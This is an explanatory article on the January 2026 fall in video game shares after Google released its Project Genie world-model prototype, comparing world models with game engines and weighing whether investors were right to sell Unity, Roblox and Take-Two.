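# The fall in video game shares after Google released Project Genie in January 2026

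## What Google released and what the game companies sell

On 29 January 2026 Google released Project Genie, a web prototype that turns a line of text or a picture into a small world the user can walk through for 60 seconds. By the close of trading the next day, shares had fallen 24% at Unity, which sells software for making games; 13% at Roblox, a game platform; and 8% at Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*.

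Project Genie runs on Genie 3, a world model from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment will look and change in response to actions. Game studios instead build their environments with a game engine, which is software that stores a game's objects and rules and computes what happens to them. Both kinds of software put a world on the screen that responds to the keyboard, but they produce it in very different ways. Naavik, a games consultancy, wrote that the market had reacted as if Google had unveiled a new engine to replace all the others.

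### World models and game engines

Genie 3 generates a world one frame at a time, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter explained in *Genie 3* (2025), the post that announced the model. The user describes a place and presses a key to move. The model predicts each new frame from the description, the frames it has already generated and the key press. This is called auto-regressive generation, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next. The model generates 24 frames a second, which leaves an average of about 42 milliseconds for each.

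Keeping the world consistent with earlier frames is difficult. If the user walks away from a building and comes back a minute later, the model has to find the building in frames from a minute ago and draw it again. Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a whole video at once, because each prediction rests on earlier ones and small errors build up. They reported that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back about one minute. In one example, the trees beside a building kept their appearance as they went in and out of view. Genie 3 did this without a 3D representation of the scene, unlike techniques such as Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a real place in 3D from many photographs.

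In *World Model News* (2026), Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California, described testing Project Genie in the first days after its release. The tester gave it a Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers in the 1930s, then turned around inside the picture and saw a landscape that Lange's camera had never recorded, in plausible period detail. The scene held together for about thirty seconds before the textures softened and the shapes became less distinct. Starling Lab also pointed out that places the user never turns to look at are never generated.

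A game engine works from a stored record of the game's world. Roblox's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the securities regulator, describes the company's own engine. It keeps the parts of a game, such as shapes, surface textures and animations, in a permanent record structured as a tree. When a player acts, a physics program works out how the solid objects move and updates the record, and the player's device then draws the scene. Roblox splits the computation between its servers and the players' devices, and copies the data between them, so that people in different countries can share one world.

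When a player walks past a wooden crate and then turns back, a game engine redraws the crate from a stored entry that records its position and perhaps its weight. The entry remains while the crate is out of view. Genie 3 has no such entry, so it has to predict the crate afresh, using the earlier frames that showed it. In symbols, an engine computes s′ = f(s, a), where s is the stored state of the world, a is the player's input and f stands for the rules, and then draws s′. A world model like Genie 3 keeps no separate s and instead samples the next frame from a probability distribution, p(next frame | earlier frames, input, description).

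Programmers can make an engine deterministic, so that the same state and input always give the same result. For example, a jump that clears a gap will clear it again if the player repeats it exactly. Project Genie doesn't guarantee this, and Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, warns that a world regenerated from the same prompts can come out differently.

In exchange, the world model offers speed and breadth. The user types a sentence and the place appears within seconds. Nobody has to model a crate, paint it or write the rule that makes it fall over.

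### Project Genie as released

Google demonstrated Genie 1 in February 2024 and Genie 2 in December 2024 but did not let the public use either. It gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators in August 2025. Project Genie was the first version that ordinary customers could try. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes it as an "experimental research prototype" with three functions.

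In "world sketching", the user describes a character and a setting, or uploads an image, and chooses whether to travel on foot, on horseback, by car or through the air. The user also picks a first-person view, through the character's eyes, or a third-person view from outside. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, produces a still preview that the user can correct before entering the world. In "world exploration", Genie 3 generates the path ahead as the user moves. The controls resemble those of many computer games, with the W, A, S and D keys for movement, the spacebar for jumping and the arrow keys for the camera. "World remixing" lets the user make a new world by altering the prompts behind an existing one, including those in a public gallery. At the end the user can download a video of the visit. The user cannot export a world as a set of objects for a studio to load into a game engine,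 because Genie 3 produces frames and no 3D geometry.

Rivas and colleagues listed robotics, animation, fiction and the exploration of real or historical places as things Genie 3 could simulate, but they did not list games. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had put most emphasis on training AI agents, which can practise tasks in generated worlds before they are trusted with tasks in the real one. But users immediately tried to make games. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that in a test by The Verge, Project Genie imitated the styles of *Super Mario* and *The Legend of Zelda* until Google's filters began to block such requests.

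The prototype had obvious limits from the first day, and Google listed most of them. Sessions ended after 60 seconds. It streamed 720p video at roughly 24 frames a second, while many modern games run at 60 and at a much higher resolution. Characters sometimes ignored the controls or responded late. Worlds could depart from the prompt, the uploaded image or ordinary physics.

The time limit had as much to do with cost as with the model's abilities. Genie 3 could already sustain a few minutes of interaction in August. Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie work, told TechCrunch that Google chose 60 seconds so it could serve more people, because during a session "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours" (*I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, 2026). Publishers of conventional games don't have this cost, since the player's own console or phone usually draws the picture.

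Google also left out some features it had shown in August, most notably "promptable world events", which let a user type an instruction mid-session to change the weather or add a character. Without them, users of Project Genie could do little more than move and look around. Other limits came from Genie 3 itself. In August, Parker-Holder and Fruchter had said that agents could perform only a limited range of actions, and that modelling several independent characters in one shared world was an unsolved research problem. Readable text usually appeared only if the user had included it in the description.

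Access came with Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive subscription for individuals, and was at first limited to adults in the United States. Press accounts give its price as either $125 or about $250 a month. Both figures are correct, because *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) set the price at $249.99 a month, with half off the first three months for new subscribers. SubChoice's price listing, *Google AI Ultra* (2026), still recorded a promotional rate of $124.99 on Google's US page on 1 March 2026, after Project Genie had launched. Subscribers paid nothing extra for the worlds.

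### How the three companies earn money

Unity is best known for its engine, but Create, the part of the business that sells it, brought in only $621 million of the company's $1,850 million revenue in 2025, or 34%, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Create's revenue comes from subscriptions to the engine and related tools, along with technical support, consulting and cloud services. Its customers include carmakers, retailers and manufacturers as well as game studios. Its main competitors are Epic Games' Unreal Engine, free alternatives such as Godot, and the engines that large studios build for themselves.

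The other $1,228 million came from Grow, which is mostly advertising. Many mobile games are free to download, and their makers earn money by showing advertisements, often for other games. Unity runs auctions for this advertising space and keeps part of what advertisers pay. It also publishes mobile games for small studios. The split between the two businesses was almost the same in 2024, so investors knew about it long before Project Genie appeared.

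Accounts differ on how much Unity's advertising business depends on its engine. Svanda, in *Gaming Stocks Under Fire*, a newsletter that looks for shares likely to fall, argued that if fewer developers make games with Unity's tools, Unity can sell advertisements in fewer games. But Unity says it sells advertising in games whether or not their makers used its engine, so a studio that gave up the engine could remain an advertising customer. A threat to game engines would directly affect a third of Unity's revenue, but its effect on the rest is less certain.

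Roblox runs a platform on which users play games made mostly by other users. It gives away Roblox Studio, the tool for building them, and pays to host them. In 2025, an average of 127 million accounts were active each day, for an average of 2.7 hours each, but only about 1.8 million paid for anything on a given day. Nearly all the money comes from sales of Robux, a virtual currency that players spend on clothes for their characters, special powers or entry to particular games. Roblox keeps part of each Robux transaction and passes the rest to the game's creator, who can exchange earned Robux for real money after reaching a minimum. Roblox paid creators more than $1.5 billion in these exchanges in 2025, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement and 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

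Roblox attributes its growth to two self-reinforcing effects. More games attract more players, whose spending attracts more creators, and players bring their friends. A tool that let anyone generate a world from a sentence might give Roblox's creators more to offer, or it might draw them and their players away from Roblox.

Take-Two is a traditional publisher that funds, owns and sells games. It uses engines to make them, but its products are the finished games and their brands. Its three main labels are Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*; 2K, which makes basketball and wrestling series; and Zynga, which makes mobile games. In the *Form 8-K* it filed in May 2026, Take-Two reported revenue of $6.66 billion for the year to March. Half came from mobile games such as *Toon Blast*. Across all its games, 78% of revenue came from advertising inside the games and from what people spent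 while playing, on virtual currency and added content for example, rather than from purchases of the games themselves. *Grand Theft Auto V*, released in 2013, and its online version were still among the largest earners. The filing also gave 19 November 2026 as the release date for *Grand Theft Auto VI* and forecast that net bookings, the company's preferred measure of sales, would rise from $6.72 billion to at least $8 billion in the year of that release.

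A one-minute demonstration put none of this revenue at risk on 30 January. But a share's price reflects all the profits investors expect the company to make, with distant years counting for less because the money arrives later and is less certain. Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year, its profits will then grow by 5% a year for ever, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or $20, and almost four fifths of that value comes from profits more than five years away. If investors now expect growth of 3.5%, the share is worth about $15.40, a fall of 23%, even though next year's profit has not changed. The three game companies were especially exposed to such changes in expectations because they had no current profits. All of them took in more cash from their operations than they spent, but under standard accounting rules Unity lost $401 million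 in 2025 and Take-Two lost $298 million in its year to March 2026. Roblox lost $1.07 billion in 2025, as WN Hub reported in *Roblox earned $4.9 billion in 2025, setting a record* (2026). Unity has also never paid a dividend, so its shareholders gain only if the share price rises. In its 10-K, it warned them that the price had moved before on announcements by "competitors or perceived competitors", including announcements not directly related to its business.

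## How far the shares fell

Google announced Project Genie on Thursday 29 January, and the shares fell steeply in New York on Friday. In *Video game company stock prices dip*, Peters (2026) reported Friday's closing prices and percentage changes for Roblox, Take-Two and Unity for The Verge, a technology news site. Thursday's closes for Roblox and Take-Two can be calculated from those figures. Roblox closed at $65.76 on Friday, down 13.17%, so its Thursday close was 65.76 ÷ (1 − 0.1317), or about $75.73. Unity's Thursday close comes from Fintool's *Google's AI World Generator Wipes $15 Billion Off Gaming Stocks* (2026).

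| Company | Close, Thursday 29 January | Close, Friday 30 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | $38.40 | $29.10 | −24.2% |
| Roblox | about $75.73 | $65.76 | −13.2% |
| Take-Two | about $239.27 | $220.30 | −7.9% |

All three shares touched six-month lows that day, Valentine (2026) noted in *Google's Project Genie Seemingly Causes Some Investors to Lose Faith in Roblox*, on the games site IGN. Roblox had already been falling since November. Unity would have to rise 32% from Friday's close of $29.10 to get back to Thursday's price of $38.40.

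### Why the reports disagree

Many articles appeared while the New York market was still open and gave the share price at the time of writing. An early report on Investing.com, a financial news site, put Unity's fall at 12%. XTB's *Gaming companies with huge discounts* (2026), a broker's note stamped 18:25, put it at 18%. If XTB was using Central European Time, that was 12:25 in New York, almost three hours after trading opened. *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026), from the news agency Reuters, reported a 21% fall in afternoon trading.

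Other reports did not give the time of day for their figures. The investment site Seeking Alpha put Unity's fall at 21.6%, according to GamesRadar+, which quoted its figures the following week. Tech4Gamers' *Video Game Company Stocks Fall Sharply* gave almost the same figure for Unity but a larger fall for Take-Two. Straw's *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement* put Unity's fall at 22.5%. Fintool's figures were closest to the final ones.

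| Report | Time of price | Unity | Roblox | Take-Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTB | 18:25, probably Central European Time | −18% | −11% | −9% |
| Kachwala (Reuters) | Afternoon in New York | −21% | over −12% | −10% |
| Seeking Alpha, quoted by GamesRadar+ | Not given | −21.6% | −12.3% | −9% |
| Tech4Gamers | Not given | −21.58% | −12.65% | −10.59% |
| Straw | Not given | −22.5% | −12.84% | −10.56% |
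| Fintool | Not given | −24.9% | −12.9% | −8.8% |
| Peters | Close | −24.2% | −13.2% | −7.9% |

Unity and Roblox closed below the prices Reuters had quoted during the session, while Take-Two recovered part of its loss by the close. Wccftech's *Google's Project Genie Experiment Causes Video Game Stocks to Suddenly Crash* (2026), published on Saturday morning, still gave a mid-session figure of 18.8% as Unity's loss for the previous day.

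A few reports measured the fall from a different starting point. Notebookcheck, a technology site, wrote that Take-Two had at one point fallen more than 11% from its opening price on Friday. Falls are usually measured from the previous day's close, which can differ a good deal from the opening price when news breaks overnight.

The largest figure in circulation for Unity was wrong. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* reported that the share had closed at $38.40 and then dropped to as low as $27.80 the next day, "a drop of 35%", but the fall between those prices is 27.6%. A 35% fall would have taken Unity to $24.96, a price it did not reach on Friday. The 27.6% fall was to a low during the day, not the day's final result. Fintool recorded a slightly deeper low of $27.54, 28.3% below Thursday's close, before Unity recovered to $29.10.

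### Warsaw, Tokyo and the shares that hardly moved

CD Projekt, the Polish studio behind *The Witcher* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, fell by about 8% on Friday, according to Wccftech and Quinn's *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder*. Straw reported a fall of 8.91%. The Warsaw exchange closes at about 11 a.m. New York time, so only the last hour and a half of its session overlapped with the selling in the United States.

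CD Projekt's shares had risen 7.45% on Wednesday 28 January, after three sessions of falls. That was the biggest gain of the day in Warsaw's WIG20 index of large companies, according to *Analiza techniczna* (2026), a daily note from the Polish broker DM BOŚ. Leaving aside Thursday's trading, Friday's 8% fall left the shares about 1% below Tuesday's close (1.0745 × 0.92 ≈ 0.989).

It is unclear whether Nintendo's shares fell before those of the American companies or alongside them. Straw reported that they were down 4.79% on Friday and Valentine just under 5%, but neither specified which market the price came from. Nintendo's main listing is in Tokyo, where Friday's session ended at 1:30 a.m. New York time, eight hours before American trading began. Its shares also trade in the United States through depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares held abroad. Valentine gave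 the loss as it stood "at the time this piece was written", late in the American day, which suggests that the price was for the receipts and that Nintendo fell alongside the American companies.

Capcom, the Japanese publisher of *Resident Evil*, and Tencent, the Chinese technology group, barely moved on Friday. Their markets had been shut for hours when the selling started, not about to close as Wccftech supposed. Capcom then lost 7.4% on Monday 2 February, the first trading day in Tokyo after Friday's falls in New York. PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* reported the drop and noted that Capcom had also just published its financial results, so Project Genie is only one possible reason for it. Nintendo fell by as much as 11% on Wednesday 4 February, which Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026) attributed to disappointing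 earnings.

Shares in Electronic Arts, which publishes the *Madden* American football games, hardly moved. An investor group led by the Saudi Arabian government was buying the company. Once a buyer has agreed to pay a fixed price, shares tend to trade close to that price and move on news about whether the deal will go through. Svanda called the company "basically immune to any news" for this reason. We can therefore infer very little from its stable share price about what investors thought of Project Genie.

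Microsoft owns *Minecraft* and *Call of Duty*, but games bring in too little of its revenue for a scare about them to noticeably affect its share price. Epic Games, which makes Unreal Engine, has no publicly traded shares.

Reports conflict on Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*. PocketGamer.biz described its shares as unaffected, while Valentine reported a 7% fall on Friday but warned against reading much into it. The shares were trading at about $1 in the United States, so a seven-cent move was about 7%. They had also fallen sharply earlier in January, when Ubisoft announced layoffs, studio closures and cancelled games.

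Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 0.03%. This does not rule out that investors sold Unity and bought Alphabet because they expected Google to take Unity's business. Alphabet is so large that a gain equal to the total value the three game companies lost would have raised its own value by well under 1%, which ordinary daily movements could easily hide.

### Monday and Tuesday

The shares kept falling the next week, though the figures for Monday and Tuesday are less exact. The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*, published with the company's results on Tuesday 3 February, reported that Take-Two's shares had fallen 12% "since Friday". If measured from Thursday's close, that implies a price of about $211, 4% below Friday's close.

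Svanda, writing a few days after the release, estimated the losses at about 15% each for Take-Two and Roblox and more than 35% for Unity. These are round numbers without closing prices, and they may include some trading after Take-Two's results. If they are roughly right, nearly all of Roblox's fall came on Friday. A 35% fall would put Unity below $25, about 14% under its Friday close. Svanda also noted a fall at AppLovin, which competes with Unity in mobile advertising.

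### The market value lost

Fintool estimated that Friday's selling removed about $15 billion from the combined market value of the three companies: $4.1 billion at Unity, $6.9 billion at Roblox and $3.9 billion at Take-Two. The article should be read with some caution because it is credited to an AI agent and contains at least one obvious mistake. It called the fall Unity's worst since 2002, but Unity's shares have traded publicly only since 2020. The loss figures are still consistent with the share prices given in the article, and they can be recalculated from the official closing prices.

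By the close, Unity had lost an estimated $3.97 billion in market value, Roblox $7.0 billion and Take-Two $3.5 billion. Fintool valued Unity at $12.3 billion when the share stood at $28.83, which implies about 427 million shares, and each lost $9.30 by the close. Roblox's loss of $6.9 billion when it was down 12.9% implies that the company was worth $53.5 billion on Thursday, and it closed down 13.17%. Take-Two's loss of $3.9 billion when it was down 8.8% implies a starting value of $44.3 billion, and it closed down 7.93%. Windows Central's *Gaming stocks tank as investors panic over Google's Genie 3 AI* also put Take-Two's loss for the day at over $3.5 billion.

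The combined loss in market value is about $14.5 billion, though rounding in Fintool's figures could shift it by $100 million to $200 million either way. Unity had the largest one-day percentage fall, but Roblox accounts for almost half of the combined loss because it had been worth more than three times as much as Unity.

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares, including the many that did not trade that day. Friday's fall did not change the companies' bank balances, although a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay employees in shares.

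### What the press named as the cause

Kachwala's Reuters report attributed the fall to Google's release. It said Project Genie could disrupt the way studios had made games for over a decade, and contrasted the tool with engines such as Unity and Unreal. It also said Project Genie might shorten development, which for some expensive games takes five to seven years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Kachwala did not explain why investors would sell Take-Two shares on news that might make its games cheaper to produce.

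Seeking Alpha also linked the falls to Project Genie, and GamesRadar+ repeated the link as fact, writing that the reveal had "caused some massive stock drops". Tyler Wilde relied on Seeking Alpha too in PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*, but was more doubtful. Wilde asked whether the falls "really were a reaction to Project Genie" and thought such a reaction would be "awfully premature", since the tool did not affect the prospects of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Wilde gave no percentages and suggested no other cause.

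Valentine gave the fullest explanation of why these companies in particular had fallen. In the IGN article, Valentine argued that investors had lost confidence in "platforms", the places and tools with which people make games, more than in games themselves. Unity and Roblox fit that description, but Take-Two fits it less well. Valentine reasoned that Take-Two might release a new version of *Grand Theft Auto Online* with player-made games, and that those players might use Project Genie instead. That relies on rumours about a product Take-Two had not announced. The theory also does not easily explain why CD Projekt, which is best known for long, scripted single-player games, fell by about as much as Take-Two.

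Video Games Chronicle wrote that investors appeared to have reacted to AI enthusiasts' claims that later versions of Project Genie would reduce the need for game developers. Straw attributed the selling to fear of competition and of AI's growing role in the industry.

Many of the articles that agree on the cause drew on the same few reports, so the case is weaker than their number makes it look. Peters cited Reuters, while PC Gamer and GamesRadar+ cited Seeking Alpha, and Valentine credited Investing.com with making the connection first. Kachwala, Wilde and Valentine quoted no investors who had sold shares because of Project Genie. They inferred the motive from the order of events, since Google released a striking product on Thursday and the shares fell sharply on Friday.

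## The case that investors were right to sell

If investors sold because of Project Genie, as the press reported, the case that they were right starts from the fact that a share's price depends mostly on profits many years away. How fast world models improve therefore matters more than what Project Genie could do in January. If the improvement continues, building a game world will become quick and cheap, and established companies will face many more rivals. Small studios making mobile games, Unity's core customers, have the most reason to switch tools. If they make fewer games with Unity, it may have fewer places to sell advertising.

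Svanda argued much of this within days of the release and concluded that investors "may be getting this one right". Svanda is a former registered research analyst, according to Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter *Short Ideas*, and writes for short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. A writer with that audience looks for reasons a company will do badly, so the argument needs checking.

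Svanda had warned readers about Unity since September 2025, naming AI as one of several problems. By early February the shares had fallen more than 40% since then, and Svanda put the fall since Project Genie's release at about 35%. On those figures, Unity lost less than a tenth of its value in the four months before the release, and most of the fall came in the few days after it.

### How fast the models were improving

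In the imaginary company used earlier to explain share prices, almost four fifths of the value comes from profits more than five years away. If investors decide that AI will take 30% of those later profits, the share price should fall by 24% today, even if the company loses nothing in the next five years. An investor who thinks this way would give little weight to Project Genie's 60-second limit, which may be gone by 2027.

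Such an investor could extrapolate from Google's own models. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) described the previous model in December 2024, eight months before Genie 3. The figure below for Genie 2's memory comes from TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025).

| | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | Mostly 10–20 seconds in Google's examples, up to a minute | A few minutes |
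| Memory of places out of view | About 10 seconds | About a minute |
| Play in real time | Only with a faster version that produced worse pictures | Yes, at 24 frames a second |

Genie's memory grew about sixfold in eight months. At that pace, it would cover about an hour of play by early 2027.

Two models are very little to base a forecast on, though, and the forecast depends on which figures one compares. The longest sessions grew from one minute with Genie 2 to a few with Genie 3, a much smaller increase than if one starts from Genie 2's typical 10–20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3* found the step between these models less dramatic at first glance than the earlier move from two-dimensional worlds to three-dimensional ones. Longer memory also takes more computation because, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter explained, the history behind each new frame grows throughout the session.

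All these figures had been public since August, so the rate of improvement was not news on 29 January. One can also object that a longer-lasting world still lacks the rules and stored objects of a game. Still, investors had good reason to look past the 60-second limit, which Google had set partly to save computing power. They had much less reason to be confident about when, or whether, a world model could replace a game engine.

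### Cheaper worlds and more rivals

The faster, cheaper development that Kachwala thought possible should benefit a publisher's shareholders, but it would also lower costs for everyone else, including people who could never before afford to make a game. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University, told Reuters to expect a real transformation once AI produces experiences "uniquely its own", rather than just speeding up the existing way of working.

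In a later article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *Unity张俊波：世界模型来了，但“一句话生成游戏”还不现实*, Liu (2026) wrote that if a game that once took three months can be released in three weeks, the first result may be oversupply. Games would become more alike, and players' attention would become more expensive to win. Zhang Junbo, the chief executive of Unity China, told Yicai that large budgets and teams would matter less and that players would demand higher quality.

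Many new game worlds would not necessarily draw players away from existing ones. Video Games Chronicle quoted Robert Coolbrith, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, as saying that Friday's falls "largely discount the importance of" creativity and social or network effects. Roblox has a network effect when players bring their friends, and someone who plays there to be with friends gets little from a better-looking world with nobody else in it.

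Svanda did not expect the biggest games to suffer soon either. *Call of Duty*, *Grand Theft Auto* and *World of Warcraft* each have hundreds of people working on them and budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. Svanda thought a small team using AI could not match them for "quite a long time", and compared them to Hollywood blockbusters. On this argument, investors had reason to sell Take-Two because of its mobile games, which bring in half its revenue and belong to the part of the market Svanda thought most vulnerable, but not because of *Grand Theft Auto*. The 8% fall at CD Projekt, which is known for big-budget games, is hard to justify on the same argument.

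A flood of new games could even help Unity. Zhang expects AI to benefit engine companies because it makes game development easier for newcomers and engines easier for them to use. More games would hurt Unity only if developers could make them without its engine.

### Unity's price rises and its smallest customers

Svanda thought Unity was badly placed to face a new competitor because it had little room to grow. The developers of 82 of the top 100 mobile games already subscribed to its tools, and some of the others were small independents who might never subscribe. Unity could still raise its prices, and it had recently done so. A copy of its email to customers, which slazer2au posted on the forum Lemmy, announced a 5% rise for the Pro and Enterprise plans from 12 January 2026, less than three weeks before Project Genie appeared. Existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal.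 MMOHuts' *Unity tops Q4 guidance, posts $503M quarter, but Stock Crashes 25%+* mentioned a December report that Unity planned to require its largest Enterprise customers to spend at least $250,000 a year.

Svanda called Unity's position a "quandary" because companies usually respond to a cheaper rival by cutting prices, which would have undone the price increases Unity relied on.

Svanda overstated how much Unity relied on price rises, however. The newsletter credited them with most of the company's revenue growth over the past several quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, Unity's revenue was $46 million higher than a year earlier, but only $13 million of that came from Create, the engine business, and the other $33 million came from Grow. Price rises therefore cannot account for most of the company's growth, though they may account for most of Create's.

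Svanda expected the "bottom tier" of Unity's developers to leave. Developers use Unity mainly for mobile games, which cost a fraction of what console or PC games do to make. Someone making a simple game on a tiny budget could gain more from a cheap AI tool than a large studio could, and would lose less if the result were rough. The argument did not depend on Google, since Svanda's September warning had also mentioned the worlds that Elon Musk's company xAI was generating.

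Unity could also earn less from its tools without any studio abandoning the engine, because it charges for its main subscriptions by the seat (per person using the software). In the annual report it filed after its shares fell, Unity warned that AI might let customers employ fewer developers and so pay for fewer seats. It also warned that AI could "disintermediate Unity from the content creation process", meaning cut it out. Companies list even remote risks in these reports, so the warnings are weak evidence that either outcome is likely.

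The obvious objection to Svanda's prediction is that most small developers pay Unity nothing. Bank of America's analysts wrote in 2025 that 70% of mobile games ran on Unity's engine but only about 10% of developers paid for it, according to the trading platform Webull. Quartr's *Unity Software (U) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reported that 90% of active creators were using Unity 6, the current version, for free. If small developers left, Unity would lose many users but very little subscription revenue.

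Bank of America advised against Unity's shares because it doubted that the company could ever earn enough from an engine that so few people paid for. Free users still have some value, since a few of them will one day run studios that pay for the engine.

Unity reported that Create's revenue rose from $150 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $157 million a year later. But most subscriptions to Create's tools last between one and five years, so a single quarter could not show many customers leaving.

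### The effect on advertising

Two thirds of Unity's revenue comes from Grow, its advertising business, so the case for a large fall in its shares is much stronger if advertising suffers as well. Svanda expected the loss of Unity-made games to hurt advertising, and suggested that this might also explain the fall in AppLovin's shares.

But a studio can stop using Unity's engine and remain an advertising customer. Svanda's explanation also does not fit AppLovin's fall well. Unity's annual report names AppLovin as a competitor in advertising, not engines, so AppLovin should not have been hurt if Unity lost engine customers. Investors may have feared for mobile games in general, or they may have been selling software shares, which were weak that month.

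A better argument is that Google could take advertising business from Unity. Unity's annual report lists Google as a competitor in advertising, and Project Genie's worlds stream from Google's computers. If people began to spend their spare time in those worlds instead of in mobile games, Google would decide whose advertisements, if any, they saw there. Project Genie would first have to become popular entertainment, and in January it was far from that, as a prototype costing up to $250 a month.

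A flood of games could also raise Unity's advertising income. Asianet Newsable's *Is Unity Stock Attractive After The Recent Selloff In Gaming Shares?* (2026) reported the investment bank Jefferies' view that a surge in AI-made games would make prominent advertising more valuable. Studios would have to bid more to get their games noticed. The expense of getting attention, which Liu described, is income for whoever sells the advertising. This is the weakest part of the case for selling Unity, because it is hard to argue both that AI will produce far more games and that the market for advertising them will shrink.

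### What a 24% fall implies

Friday's fall reduced Unity's market value from $16.6 billion to $12.6 billion, based on the 432,987,611 shares that its annual report gives for 30 January. The loss of $4.03 billion is slightly more than the earlier estimate. Debt hardly affects the calculation because Unity's $2.06 billion in cash nearly offset the $2.24 billion it owed on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

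Assume that a third of Unity's value lay in its tools, in line with their share of revenue, and that Project Genie did no harm to advertising. The tools were then worth $5.5 billion on Thursday and had to bear the whole loss of $4.03 billion, which is 73% of their value:

0.242 ÷ 0.333 ≈ 0.73

That would be a drastic judgement on a business whose sales were growing. But the share of revenue is not the share of value. A dollar of sales is worth more in a business that grows faster or keeps more of each dollar as profit. Dolphin Research's *Who Crushed U?* (2026) valued the engine at seven times its yearly sales and advertising at only four times. With the growth that Dolphin assumed for 2026, this puts about 46% of Unity's value in the tools. The answer changes a good deal with this share:

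| Tools' share of Unity's value | Loss in the tools' value, if advertising is unharmed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 97% |
| 33% | 73% |
| 46% | 53% |
| 60% | 40% |

If the tools made up less than 24% of Unity's value, even their complete loss could not explain the fall unless advertising also lost value. If they made up a third, they would have to lose 73% of their value to explain the fall, or 53% if advertising lost 10% of its value.

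Investors may instead have seen the danger as all or nothing. Let V be the value of Unity if it survives and p the chance that it becomes worthless. The share price then reflects (1 − p) × V. If investors put p at zero on Thursday and V did not change, the 24% fall means they raised p to 24% on Friday. If they had already put it at 10%, they raised it to about 32%. Both calculations assume an immediate collapse. If the collapse came only after ten years, shareholders would keep the profits made until then, so p would have to rise further to produce the same fall, from zero to about 39% with the imaginary company's growth and return.

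Investors could also have sold without expecting lower profits. If they thought Unity's future had become less certain, they might have wanted a higher return for taking the risk. For the imaginary company, raising the required return from 10% to 11.6% a year lowers the price by 24%.

These calculations measure how much investors would have had to change their minds to justify the price, assuming Project Genie caused the whole fall. They do not measure what investors thought or whether they were right. Later events cannot easily settle that question either. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Unity (U) Stock Price, News & Analysis* recorded a recovery to $51.43 a share by November 2026, but this does not prove that a 24% chance of ruin was a foolish estimate, because it left Unity a 76% chance of survival.

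Unity's high price before the fall is a better argument for the sellers. On Thursday the business was worth about 41 times its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax, the declining value of assets and, in Unity's version, the shares it gives to staff. Dolphin calculated that a multiple of 40 required this profit to grow by more than 47% a year for three years. The profit had grown by 5% in 2025, though faster towards the end of the year. With expectations that high, a modest new doubt could justify a large fall. After Friday's selling, Unity was still worth $12.6 billion, more than Dolphin's deliberately cautious estimate of about $11 billion. Dolphin called the selling excessive only after further falls had taken Unity below $9 billion in February.

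### What the analysts did

Few professional analysts went as far as Svanda. The Swiss bank UBS lowered its price target for Unity to $32, citing competition from Meta and Project Genie, according to the trading site StocksToTrade (2026). A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time. The investment firm Wedbush cut its target from $37 to $30 on 12 February, the day after Unity published its results. Wedbush's reasons included the threat from AI, a weak forecast for the next quarter and a change of strategy, according to *Wedbush Cuts Target Price on Unity (U) to $30* (Tripon, 2026). Wedbush still kept its "Outperform" rating, meaning it expected the share to do better than the market.

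StocksToTrade also listed Bank of America's cut to its price target for Unity, to $18, alongside the news about Project Genie. Fatima (2026) reported in *BofA Lowers Unity Software (U) PT to $18 Citing Premium Valuation* that the bank had made the cut on 26 January, three days before the release. Its analysts supported selling Unity because they thought it was "priced for perfection" and much too expensive next to other advertising companies, not because of Project Genie.

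Other analysts defended Unity. Barchart reported that William Blair kept its "Outperform" rating after the fall and that BTIG repeated its advice to buy, with a price target of $60. On 10 February, the day before the results, Oppenheimer raised its rating to "Outperform". Its analyst Martin Yang called the fear that world models would displace game engines "fundamentally misplaced" (Perry, 2026, *What's Going On With Unity Software Stock Today?*). Yet Yang's price target was $36, below the $38.40 at which Unity had closed on the day Google released Project Genie.

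## The case that investors misread the tool

Most analysts and games-industry commentators quoted in the press in early February agreed with Yang that investors had misunderstood world models. Dylan Becker of the investment bank William Blair told Bloomberg that worries about Project Genie were "overblown", Video Games Chronicle reported. Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at the Polish bank mBank, called the tool a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" in which users could not crouch, climb, dodge or shoot, according to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer* (2026).

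Naavik called the market's reaction a "category error", saying investors had mistaken Project Genie for a game engine. Andrew Marok of the investment bank Raymond James described a similar mistake in a note upgrading Take-Two's shares. He wrote that investors had seen that world models can generate environments and had jumped to the conclusion that game engines were obsolete.

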